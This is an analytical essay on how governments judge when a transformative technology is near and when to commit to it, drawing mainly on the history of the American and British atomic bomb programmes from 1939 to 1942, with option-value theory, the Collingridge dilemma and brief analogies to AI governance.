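# Strategic timing in technology races: how governments judge that a transformative capability is near, and when to act

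## What has to be judged: likelihood, date, rivals, and the costs of acting early or late

Strategic timing in a technology race is the choice of when a government commits to a new technology, denies it to a rival or restrains it, at a stage when nobody knows whether the technology will work or how soon. The choice matters most for a transformative capability: a technology that would greatly change the balance of power or the economy if it worked, such as the atomic bomb, or artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human intellectual work. A technology race exists when at least two states or firms try to reach such a capability first, or believe that the other is trying. (The belief is enough.)

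The best-documented case began in January 1939, when news spread that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split the uranium atom. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes how quickly events followed. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently seen that a chain reaction might be possible. On 29 April the New York Times reported on the possibility of large uranium explosions, and on the same day a secret meeting in Germany led directly to a project in the war office. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, thought building a bomb would require turning the whole United States into a factory. In October a letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard had prepared in August brought the matter to President Roosevelt. He had to decide how to respond without knowing what a bomb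 would cost or whether it was years or decades away, and the likeliest enemy had already started.

### Four judgements

A government in that position must judge four things, and it is easy to mistake a disagreement about one for a disagreement about another.

Feasibility is whether anyone can build a technology at a cost someone could pay. By late April 1939, published measurements showed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep the process going. Nobody knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed or how much work it took to purify a kilogram, and the cost of a bomb is roughly the product of the two. If each guess may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the product may be wrong by a factor of ten thousand. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only a high enough bid wins anything. A government that spends too little loses its money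 and gets no bomb. He therefore counts the mere fact that a bomb was possible among the most important secrets of the war.

The arrival date is when someone first has the capability in working form. A capability can be feasible long before then. The centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for purifying uranium, needed only existing engineering, but American, British and Soviet teams all had trouble with it during the Second World War and turned to other methods. Small teams made it work after the war, and it proved about fifty times as efficient as the alternatives. An adviser who said in 1942 that centrifuges were possible would have been right, but that advice would not have helped a government that needed a bomb by 1945.

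A government also has to judge its rival's position, including what the rival has, what it knows, and whether it is trying at all. The evidence is mostly indirect, and a government's attempts to hide its work can reveal it. In 1940 the Soviets noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. A government would like to know the lead, the time by which one party is ahead of its nearest rival. The American lead over the Soviet Union turned out to be four years, and historians often say that Soviet spying shortened it by one or two years.

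An arrival date means little without an estimate of response time, the years between a government's decision to act and the point at which its action takes effect. A weapon five years away is not yet urgent for a government that can respond in one year, but a government that needs six years is already too late. Response time is not easy to judge, even though it concerns the government's own side. The United States took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, but it was fully committed for only the last three, so three years is a fair estimate of its response time once it had decided to act. Other actions take far less time. A physicist can withhold a result from a journal in an afternoon.

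### Too early and too late

A false alarm occurs when a government acts because it wrongly judged a capability, or a rival's lead, to be near. It wastes money, but in 1939 scientific talent was scarcer than money. Scientific work made up only 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the full-scale American bomb programme, yet Ord argues that no country could have found many more elite scientists before the war ended, and radar needed the same people. A bomb project that led nowhere would have taken scientists away from radar work that the war certainly needed.

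Early commitment also fixes designs before anyone knows which is right. Ord gives this explanation for the centrifuge, saying that the American and Soviet teams settled on a basic layout too quickly and then tinkered with it when they should have rethought the main elements.

Starting early can also provoke the race it was meant to guard against. A rival that hears of a large programme learns that it may soon face the capability and that competent people think the technology can work. The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme in 1942, the year its spies reported that the Americans, the British and the Germans were all working on a bomb, and expanded it again immediately after Hiroshima removed any doubt that one could be built.

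Late recognition is inaction, or slow action, by a government that judged a capability distant or impossible when it was near. The obvious danger is that a rival gets there first. A less obvious one is that no time remains for safeguards. Key ideas leaked from guarded sites in the American and British wartime programmes within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. Ord infers that AI developers who plan to build powerful systems first and address safety just before the end would find rivals close behind them and have almost no lead time for the safety work. He concedes that the leak rate may not carry over, because Soviet spying drew on an unusual supply of ideologically committed recruits, but he guesses that spying will continue to work well.

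Acting late also closes off choices. Szilard had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it. In early 1939 he wanted to ask the few physicists likely to rediscover it to do the same, but a bad cold delayed him. He eventually persuaded Fermi, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris decided to publish, and after their articles of March and April nobody could contain the news. It is doubtful that Szilard would have persuaded the French even without the delay. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) raise the same worry about AI, arguing that the institutions to govern it take years to build and that a government that waits for unmistakable risks will probably start too late.

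### A model of the decision

The tradeoff between acting early and acting late can be illustrated with a toy model, which uses invented numbers and is not a published result. Let F(t) be the probability that a rival acquires the capability within t years. Let r be the response time, L the loss from being late, and V what a government saves by waiting a year, in money, talent and avoided blunders.

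A government that commits today is ready in r years, so it is late with probability F(r). If it waits a year before committing, it is late with probability F(r + 1). The year's delay therefore costs

L × [F(r + 1) − F(r)]

and the government should act now if that exceeds V.

Suppose r = 3, about the number of years the bomb took at full commitment. Suppose also that F(3) = 10%, F(4) = 16%, L = 100 and V = 4. The expected loss from delay is 100 × (0.16 − 0.10) = 6, which is more than 4, so acting now is better than waiting, even though there is an 84% chance that the capability will not arrive in the next four years.

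A government can also hedge by taking a small, reversible step that provides information or shortens the response time without full commitment, such as having a few dozen scientists measure the unknown quantities. Suppose the hedge costs 1 and cuts the response time from 3 years to 2 by the end of the year. A government that hedges today and commits in full next year is ready in year 3, the same date as if it had committed in full today, and it keeps V.

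| Choice | Ready in | Chance of being late | Expected loss | Saved by waiting | Cost of hedge | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit in full now | year 3 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, commit next year | year 4 | 16% | 16 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Hedge now, commit next year | year 3 | 10% | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

The hedge beats both alternatives, assuming it shortens the response by a full year. If it shortens the response by only six months, and F(3.5) is 13%, the net cost is 13 − 4 + 1 = 10, no better than committing at once. If the hedge is a committee that meets and files reports but doesn't shorten the response at all, the net cost is 13, which is worse than simply waiting.

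F depends on whether the bomb is possible as well as on when it would arrive. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that the bomb is possible and, if it is, a 20% chance that it arrives within three years and a 32% chance that it arrives within four. Multiplying these gives the 10% and 16% above. If the adviser then sees proof that the bomb is possible, but learns nothing new about anyone's schedule, both figures double and the loss from a year's delay rises from 6 to 12.

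Suppose the capability seems much nearer, with F(3) = 60% and F(4) = 63%. A year's delay now adds only 3 to the expected loss, which is less than V, so the formula favors waiting even though the danger has become six times as likely within three years. This is because most of the risk falls within the three years this response needs to take effect, even if the government starts now. A capability this near calls for faster action, such as cutting off a rival's materials or protecting the likely targets, and each such action has its own r in the formula. The case for a slow response is strongest when the capability seems about as many years away as the response takes to work.

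The model crudely treats lateness as all or nothing, when a government six months behind a rival may lose little and one five years behind may lose a great deal. There is also no agreed F. If a second adviser puts F(4) at 13% and changes nothing else, delay costs 3 and the advice reverses, and in 1939 competent people disagreed by much more than that. The most serious problem is that a government's own action can change F. If news of an immediate start made the rival hurry and raised F(3) from 10% to 13%, committing now would cost 13, against 12 for waiting (assuming that a start one year later left the rival no time to react).

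### What waiting is worth

Economists' old rule for investment was to go ahead if the benefits exceeded the costs. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that, when investors cannot recover their money and benefits and costs keep changing, this rule ignores that investing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance is called option value, after financial options, which give the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the idea into a general theory of investment in which spending is irreversible, uncertainty continues, and information improves but is never complete.

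Whether this theory favors waiting depends on where the information comes from. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) shows this with two small examples. In one, a project costs $3 today and next year will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability, because of changes in the outside world. It pays $3.20. Investing now earns $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, earns $1.20 half the time, or $0.60 on average, so the firm should wait.

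In the other example the uncertainty is technical, meaning that the only way to find out how hard the project is is to do it. The first phase costs $1, and there is a half chance that the project will then need a second phase costing $4. Completion pays $2.8. The firm should start, because it can stop if the second phase proves necessary. That gives it a half chance of $2.8 for an outlay of $1, for an expected gain of $0.4. If it had to finish regardless, the expected cost would be $3, more than the project pays. The firm gains nothing by waiting, because it learns nothing about the project's difficulty until it starts work.

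The main unknowns about the bomb in 1939 were technical in this sense. A government could learn how much uranium a bomb needed only by doing the work itself or by stealing the answer from a rival that had. The theory therefore supports the hedge of paying for the first phase and keeping the right to stop. Some news about a rival's progress arrives whatever a government's own laboratories do, so the prospect of such news is a better reason to hold back the full commitment. Pindyck's firm, though, has no competitor who can take the payoff while it waits, and L stands for that danger.

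Long lags further weaken the case for waiting. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked an earlier model by Bar-Ilan and Strange and found that uncertainty discourages investment when the gap between decision and result is short. When the gap is long enough, more uncertainty encourages investment up to some point and discourages it after that. The longer the gap, the higher that point. The intuition is that an investor who waits for good news, and then needs years to build, may have nothing to sell while the news is still good. These models describe firms seeking profit, so they apply to governments only by analogy. The analogy is decent because a government cannot recover lost time, just as a firm cannot recover the money it spent on a useless plant.

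### The Collingridge dilemma

In the simplest of these models, the project stays the same while information comes in, but real technologies become harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Croy (1996) retells his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but the car is very hard to change because so much else has developed around it. In the timing model, this means that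 r gets longer while one waits.

Collingridge's solution was to give up on prediction and prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. He advised keeping several options open and, where the cost of correction is unknown, choosing those with low fixed costs. The warning signs he listed were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and the Manhattan Project had all of them. About two thirds of its money went into constructing facilities, and the share was 89% for gaseous diffusion, its main method of purifying uranium. Genus and Stirling explain that, on Collingridge's account, competition makes the problem worse because competitors stop exploring alternatives and put all their effort into improving the path they share.

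Croy found a flaw in this. Ease of correction costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy adds that when time is short, as in the race to the moon, a less flexible course can be equally reasonable or more so. He asks only that some of the options under development be correctable. This seems right, and the Americans did something similar with the atomic bomb. They pursued several methods of purification and two kinds of bomb at once, spending more money because they had no time to try them one after another.

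The record is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental and safety hazards, points to decades in which industrial democracies controlled many such risks well. Control worked best where a new technology caused harm through familiar mechanisms (a pollutant's chemistry is the same whoever emits it), or where engineers could build caution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. It worked less well where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people and politics reacted, and where the capability itself was diffuse and poorly defined. Advanced AI arguably presents all of these difficulties, whereas the atomic bomb was at least a clearly defined object.

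### The physics of the bomb

The wartime decisions depended on a small amount of physics. In fission, a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it, releasing part of the energy inside the nucleus. Hahn found fission in uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

A single fission releases far too little energy to notice. A weapon needs more than 20 orders of magnitude more, which it gets from a chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that can split other nuclei and release more neutrons. If every fission causes two others, one fission leads to more than 100 billion billion in the 67th round.

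Neutrons that escape through the surface of the uranium cause no more fissions. A small lump loses so many that the reaction stops. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, and at the critical mass the reaction just sustains itself. That mass depends on the material, its purity and shape, and whether a surrounding layer reflects neutrons back in. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a reflecting layer, both too heavy for any aircraft of the time to carry.

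Uranium atoms come in different weights, called isotopes. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without keeping the reaction going. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them using their weight difference of about 1%. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through fine barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The electromagnetic method bends a beam of uranium atoms with magnets, and the lighter atoms curve more tightly. Thermal diffusion uses a difference in temperature and is useful only for the early stages. Isotope separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

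A bomb also has to run on fast neutrons, a point that some of the wartime programmes missed for years. Physicists naturally thought of using slow neutrons, because uranium-235 absorbs them more readily. But a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would drive the uranium apart before most of it had split.

Using plutonium avoids the need to separate isotopes. A nuclear reactor, which sustains a controlled chain reaction in uranium, can run on natural uranium if it has a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. The candidates were very pure graphite and heavy water, which is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns first into neptunium, another new element, and then into plutonium-239, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction much as uranium-235 does. Because plutonium is a different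 element from uranium, chemists can extract it, which is dangerous but far cheaper than separating isotopes. The American uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

Plutonium is harder to set off than uranium-235. A uranium-235 bomb can use a gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of metal into another so that together they exceed the critical mass. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that starts the chain reaction too early for a gun to work. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which precisely shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium inward from all sides. Achieving this was among the hardest scientific problems of the whole project. By the time the Americans discovered the impurity, they had already thought of implosion and were far along the plutonium route. Ord suspects that if they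 had foreseen the problem at the start, they might well have made the mistake of abandoning plutonium.

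## The United States, 1939–1942: three years from warning to full commitment

Leo Szilard knew almost none of this physics when he thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933. Nobody had yet discovered fission, so the patent he filed the next year assumed that some nuclear process would release more neutrons than it took in. He guessed the wrong process and planned to start his search about fifteen elements away from uranium. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in 2014 that the people who took Szilard for a crank in 1934 were perhaps right, since no experiment supported his speculations (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

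Szilard asked the British government to keep the patent secret. Wellerstein reads this as a bid for attention, because a secret military patent had to pass in front of officials who might fund the work. Grace's own study of Szilard, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, leaves his motive open and finds that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether Szilard really was the model of foresight people take him for.)

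On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. Hahn found fission that same month. Szilard heard about it in early January and cabled the Admiralty on the 26th to cancel his withdrawal.

### Ten per cent

Szilard wanted to keep the idea of a chain reaction quiet, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to speak to Enrico Fermi. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

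The story comes from reminiscences that Szilard taped late in life, published in *The Intellectual Migration*. A transcript of the tape survives among his papers in *America 1938 through November 1940* and matches the published exchange almost word for word, so the editors did not polish it. Still, it is one man's memory of a conversation some two decades old, and his written outline of the same months leaves it out. His memory for sequence was also imperfect. On the tape he says he borrowed $2,000, used it to rent a gram of radium and then did his experiment, but a note in the file dates the cheque to 9 March, six days after the experiment, though he may have got the radium on credit. The exact figure of ten per cent should therefore carry little weight.

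Writers on AI risk now retell the anecdote. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes from Szilard's 1933 idea straight to Rabi's visit to Fermi without mentioning the discovery of fission in between. The omission changes the lesson. In 1934 no one had identified a reaction to give odds on. By the time of Rabi's visit, laboratories had observed fission, so Fermi was giving odds on a known reaction, and one experiment could test the first half of his guess.

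Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. By Szilard's account, they also disagreed about the odds, since he had told Rabi that fission very likely released neutrons. Rabi's reply is the better argument because it holds even if Fermi's estimate of the odds was right. A small chance of a very large loss can justify action, though how much action it justifies depends on the resources required.

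Szilard needed only a small loan to test whether fission releases neutrons. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was before they lent him anything, but he needed the experiment to find out. A less wealthy friend lent him the money. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and saw them in a single afternoon. Fermi confirmed the result by a different method. It took almost four more years to establish whether the neutrons could sustain a chain reaction in an actual mass of material.

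### Secrecy among the physicists

Both groups at Columbia sent their results to a journal and asked it to delay publication. Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another émigré physicist, then met in Washington to decide whether to publish. Szilard and Teller were against it, and Fermi agreed to abide by the majority. Before they left the city, they learned that Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had already sent a paper to *Nature*.

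Fermi saw no further point in secrecy. Szilard wanted to continue it, arguing that the French would have to agree to it too, because the Americans would know the French results while the French would not know theirs. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, deliberated for some weeks and decided to publish. According to Szilard, Pegram acted on Rabi's mistaken conclusion that the work was no longer secret. Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois who knew about it, but Szilard had told the man himself and sworn him to secrecy.

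Grace nonetheless rates the secrecy campaign above the patent. According to MIRI, she concludes that Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold many sensitive results and probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference because that project fell far behind for other reasons. The most valuable secret was Fermi's measurement, in the spring of 1940, of how many neutrons pure graphite absorbs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the number private, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. Ord notes that the Germans had a wrong measurement for graphite and never corrected it.

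That April the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to screen papers. Under this voluntary arrangement, editors of American journals sent the committee doubtful manuscripts, and its members advised whether to print them. Henry Smyth calls the arrangement very successful in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb that the government released in August 1945. Wellerstein considers the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because the habits it started turned into government secrecy and then military secrecy between 1939 and 1943.

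### The letter of 2 August 1939

The physicists had first approached the government in March 1939, when Pegram arranged for Fermi to brief the Navy. Fermi described the possibilities cautiously, and the Navy asked him to keep it informed. In July Szilard asked the Navy for money, and its adviser Ross Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research.

By then Szilard had calculated that a lattice of uranium and graphite looked promising, and he was worried about the large stocks of uranium ore in the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner, also a physicist, drove to Long Island to ask him to warn the Belgians. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction but saw the implications at once. An acquaintance then sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt. Sachs advised him to bypass the government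 departments and go to the White House. Szilard was unsure how much Roosevelt would read, so he drafted a long letter and a short one, and Einstein signed the long one.

The letter made a stronger claim about energy than about weapons. Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium seemed almost certain in the near future, and that powerful bombs were conceivable but much less certain. One bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but such bombs might well be too heavy for aircraft. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that an institute in Berlin was repeating some of the American work. He gave no estimate of a bomb's weight, cost or construction time, because nobody had one. Szilard's group hoped for official approval to help them raise private money, rather than a government bomb programme.

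Sachs received the letter on 15 August but did not see the president until 11 October. War had broken out in Europe, and Sachs insisted on presenting the case in person so that it would "come in by way of the ear", according to the Nuclear Museum. Szilard was about to look for another messenger. Roosevelt acted within days of hearing the case. On 19 October, in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), he reported that he had set up a board to investigate the possibilities thoroughly.

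### A committee and $6,000

The board, known as the Advisory Committee on Uranium, had three members. Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the Army and the Navy each sent an ordnance officer. At the first meeting, on 21 October, the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked the visiting physicists how much money they needed. Szilard said they needed $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 including the experiments to follow. Adamson told them that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that troops' morale won wars anyway. When Wigner replied politely that in that case someone might cut the Army's budget, Adamson agreed to give them the $2,000.

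Five days earlier, Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him the graphite. Its research director said he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money, and offered to sell Szilard the graphite instead.

On 1 November the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and, if the first experiments went well, fifty tons of uranium oxide. It mentioned both power and a bomb as possibilities. The $6,000 arrived in February 1940. Szilard later called it incredible that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 to the spring of 1940. The government was only partly to blame. In July 1939 Pegram had told Szilard that little could happen before the autumn, and Fermi went back to studying cosmic rays while he waited for the graphite.

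In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper on the uranium and graphite system, and Einstein told the White House that Szilard would publish it unless the government took an interest. When the committee met again in late April, its members now knew that slow neutrons split only uranium-235 and had heard that the Germans had set aside a large part of a Berlin institute for uranium work. They chose to wait for Fermi's graphite measurement. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes them as ready to proceed only on a small scale, a step or two at a time.

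The measurement showed that graphite absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than the physicists had thought, which made a reactor more likely. On 15 June an advisory group recommended about $40,000 for further measurements and $100,000 for an intermediate experiment using a fifth to a quarter of the estimated critical amounts. Szilard recalled that Briggs began the meeting by announcing that the group would dissolve at the end of it. In Szilard's account, the concern was that Congress might investigate if the government spent half a million dollars and no chain reaction followed, and that it would then be awkward to have acted on the advice of people who were not American citizens of long standing. He said the work then stalled for six months.

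### Bush takes over

That same month Roosevelt put the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, which the engineer Vannevar Bush had urged him to create to organise American science for war. Briggs stayed as chairman. Bush dropped the military members and added five scientists, and the uranium committee excluded the foreign-born physicists who had begun the work. But uranium research no longer depended on the Army and Navy for money, and it had a patron with access to the president. The uranium committee recommended support for four methods of isotope separation and for the chain-reaction work through the rest of 1940, and according to the Department of Energy, Bush approved it all.

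Funding stayed low. Columbia got its $40,000 from 1 November 1940, and until then the physicists had spent only about $3,200 of the original $6,000. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects for a total of about $300,000. For comparison, Smyth notes that the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars by then.

In the spring of 1941 Briggs asked for an outside review, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton. The committee met on 30 April and 5 May and held further discussions by mail and wire, Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee*. After this review the research committee approved $267,000. Bush also wanted an engineering view, but he found the second report, which followed in July, disappointing. Within days, according to the Department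 of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, he received a draft from London in which a British committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion.

The British had also sent their findings to Briggs, who filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over that summer to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading experimental physicist in California, about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. In September Compton and Lawrence asked for another Academy review.

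The National Academy of Sciences (1941) focused its report of 6 November on an explosive reaction in uranium-235, and warned that explosives of this kind might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years. The American review was less independent of the British one than Smyth suggests. He counts the two as independent evaluations because nobody gave the Academy's committee the British report, but Oliphant had told Lawrence, a member of the committee, the British results in person.

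### From October 1941 to September 1942

On 9 October 1941, before the November report, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. He went over the British findings and the likely cost and duration of a project, and stressed the uncertainties. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, not to go beyond research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. Production would require a further decision. Roosevelt also promised money from a special source and full exchange of information with the British, and restricted policy questions to six people, including himself.

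This was a much larger hedge than the one of 1939. In December Bush removed the work from the old structure and took charge of it himself. On 18 December the reorganised committee gave Lawrence $400,000 for electromagnetic separation, more than the total for all sixteen projects a month earlier. Bush (1942) wrote to Roosevelt in March that he had expedited the work in every way possible. In June the Army took on process development, engineering, materials and sites. In September the programme received the highest priority for materials and a new head, General Leslie Groves. Ord dates major commitment from that month.

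| Date of decision | What had changed | Who judged | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible | Briggs and two ordnance officers | $6,000, paid in February 1940 |
| June 1940 | Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than feared | Briggs's committee, now under Bush | $40,000 from November |
| July 1941 | A favourable Academy review | Bush's research committee | $267,000 |
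| October–December 1941 | The British estimate of a bomb's size, then the third Academy report | Roosevelt, advised by Bush | $400,000 in the first large grant |
| September 1942 | Design and site work under way | Roosevelt's policy group and the Army | about $1.8 billion over three years |

Ord puts American spending at $15 million up to the autumn of 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. He describes the programme as stuck for three years in a badly run committee without resources, but that seems to fit only the first two. If the government had approved only about $300,000 by November 1941, roughly 98% of the $15 million came in the ten months or so after that, a period of rapid growth when Briggs no longer ran the programme.

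The United States had a working bomb 6.5 years after the discovery of fission, at a cost of $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. That was 0.75% of one year's GDP, or nine days of American war spending. The Army spent three times as much on tanks. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but turnover was so high that about half a million worked on it at some point. When Bush asked for full production in late 1942, he expected to spend $400 million and have bombs around the end of 1944. The project cost almost five times that much, but the first bomb was ready only about six months later than he expected.

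### Why commitment took so long

Roosevelt could agree quickly in 1939 because the physicists asked only for a committee and a few thousand dollars, which he could grant without proof that a bomb would work. Full commitment meant an industrial programme on a scale that nobody had attempted. Before agreeing to that, he needed a rough estimate of how big a bomb would be and what it would take to make one.

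Briggs's committee was badly placed to find out. Its military members doubted the idea, it depended on others for funding, and its chairman feared an inquiry into a failure more than he feared delay. An official in that position is blamed personally for a false alarm, but the harm from late recognition falls on the whole country.

Briggs's filing of the British report is the best-known part of the story, but it probably delayed the decision less than the other causes. Bush had the British draft in July 1941. The official copy reached James Conant, his deputy, on 3 October, and Bush met the president six days later. Briggs's silence kept the news from the working scientists over the summer, and Wellerstein thinks that Oliphant's visit, which ended that silence, turned the American programme around. But by that account, the silence delayed the programme by weeks or a few months out of the three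 years.

The missing estimate did far more harm. The Americans first funded research on whether natural uranium and graphite could sustain a slow reaction. This was sensible, and became more so after May 1940, when the physicist Louis Turner pointed to what became the plutonium route. But this research could not establish how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. For two years, as Ord notes, the American programme did not consider a uranium-235 bomb that ran on fast neutrons, so nobody worked out how small one could be. By 1941, Wellerstein told Grace, American opinion was that reactors were probably feasible and bombs probably too difficult to be worth the effort. An estimate of the uranium-235 needed would have changed the committee's mind, but the committee was waiting for other results and had not asked for one.

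### Was the delay costly?

In February 1944, in notes for a *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard wrote that the United States had been far ahead of other countries in October 1939 but had presumably since lost that lead because administrators had taken a mistaken attitude to scientists. He was wrong about losing the lead, since Germany was nowhere near a bomb. But a quicker start might still have ended the war sooner.

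The first test came 34 months after Groves's appointment. At the same pace, a bomb in December 1944 would have required full commitment in February 1942, four months after Roosevelt had told Bush to stop short of production. Committing by then seems achievable. A bomb by June 1944, when the Allies landed in Normandy, would have required full commitment in August 1941. By then Bush had held the British draft for only a few weeks, the Academy's latest report had disappointed him, and the United States was not at war. Plutonium had been discovered only about half a year earlier, and no reactor would run until December 1942. With so little knowledge, engineers would probably have taken longer than 34 months or committed to the wrong plants.

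Research stopped for lack of small sums for about nine months before the spring of 1940, and for another four to five months between the June meeting and the November contract. If the project had finished earlier by that full amount, the first bomb would have been ready around May 1944. That is the most time that could have been saved, because faster graphite work would have brought the reactor forward but would not have produced the British estimate or built a separation plant.

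Some historians doubt that anything done in 1939 affected when the bomb was built. Wellerstein argues that without Einstein's letter, another part of the government would have set up a similar committee, perhaps in the Navy's research laboratory or under Bush, and the bomb would have arrived at about the same time. The impetus came from Britain, and Bush had the power and the will to act on it. Grace likewise finds no sign that the Uranium Committee caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein admits that his argument is speculative and goes further than most historians do, and that the committee may have kept useful scientists on uranium when other war work would have taken them.

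Ord, by contrast, lists Szilard's part in starting the American commitment among the individual contributions that changed the course of the project. A Department of Energy account also describes Roosevelt more favorably, as a man of considerable action once he had chosen a direction. These views can be reconciled with the others because the letter did start official American work, but for two years that work had little effect on when the bomb would arrive.

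It was reasonable to withhold full commitment in 1939 and 1940. According to Smyth, experiments by the spring of 1940 had neither proved a chain reaction possible nor come close to disproving it. A crash programme would have drawn physicists away from radar to work on a weapon whose size nobody knew to within a factor of a thousand. The staged decisions from October 1941 are also easy to defend, because Roosevelt funded research to answer the open questions and increased the commitment as he got answers.

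The way the government handled the hedge itself is much harder to defend. The experiments its advisers proposed in June 1940 would have cost about $140,000, less than 0.01 per cent of the bomb's eventual cost, and the government supplied $40,000 of that five months later. It could have paid to investigate every open question at once, including the size of a bomb, without taking more than a few people from radar.

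## Britain, 1940–1941: the calculation that made the bomb look practical

While Briggs's committee waited for its graphite measurement, two refugee physicists in Birmingham worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. They were Otto Frisch, who had explained fission with Lise Meitner, and Rudolf Peierls, who came from Germany. Both counted as enemy aliens. Chadwick (2021) explains in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* that the British let them study nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. Their calculation therefore took nobody away from radar work.

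### From tons to a pound

Peierls published a formula for the critical mass in 1939, but according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* he put no numbers into it, because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. The first published number was Francis Perrin's 44 tons, or 13 tons with a reflector. This figure was for uranium oxide of natural composition, as Reed explains in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, although Ord treats it as an estimate for uranium-235.

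Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235. They calculated a critical mass of about a pound. Most of the difference from Perrin's figure comes from the change of material. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explained that even a large block of ordinary uranium would not sustain a chain reaction, because collisions slow too many neutrons to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them.

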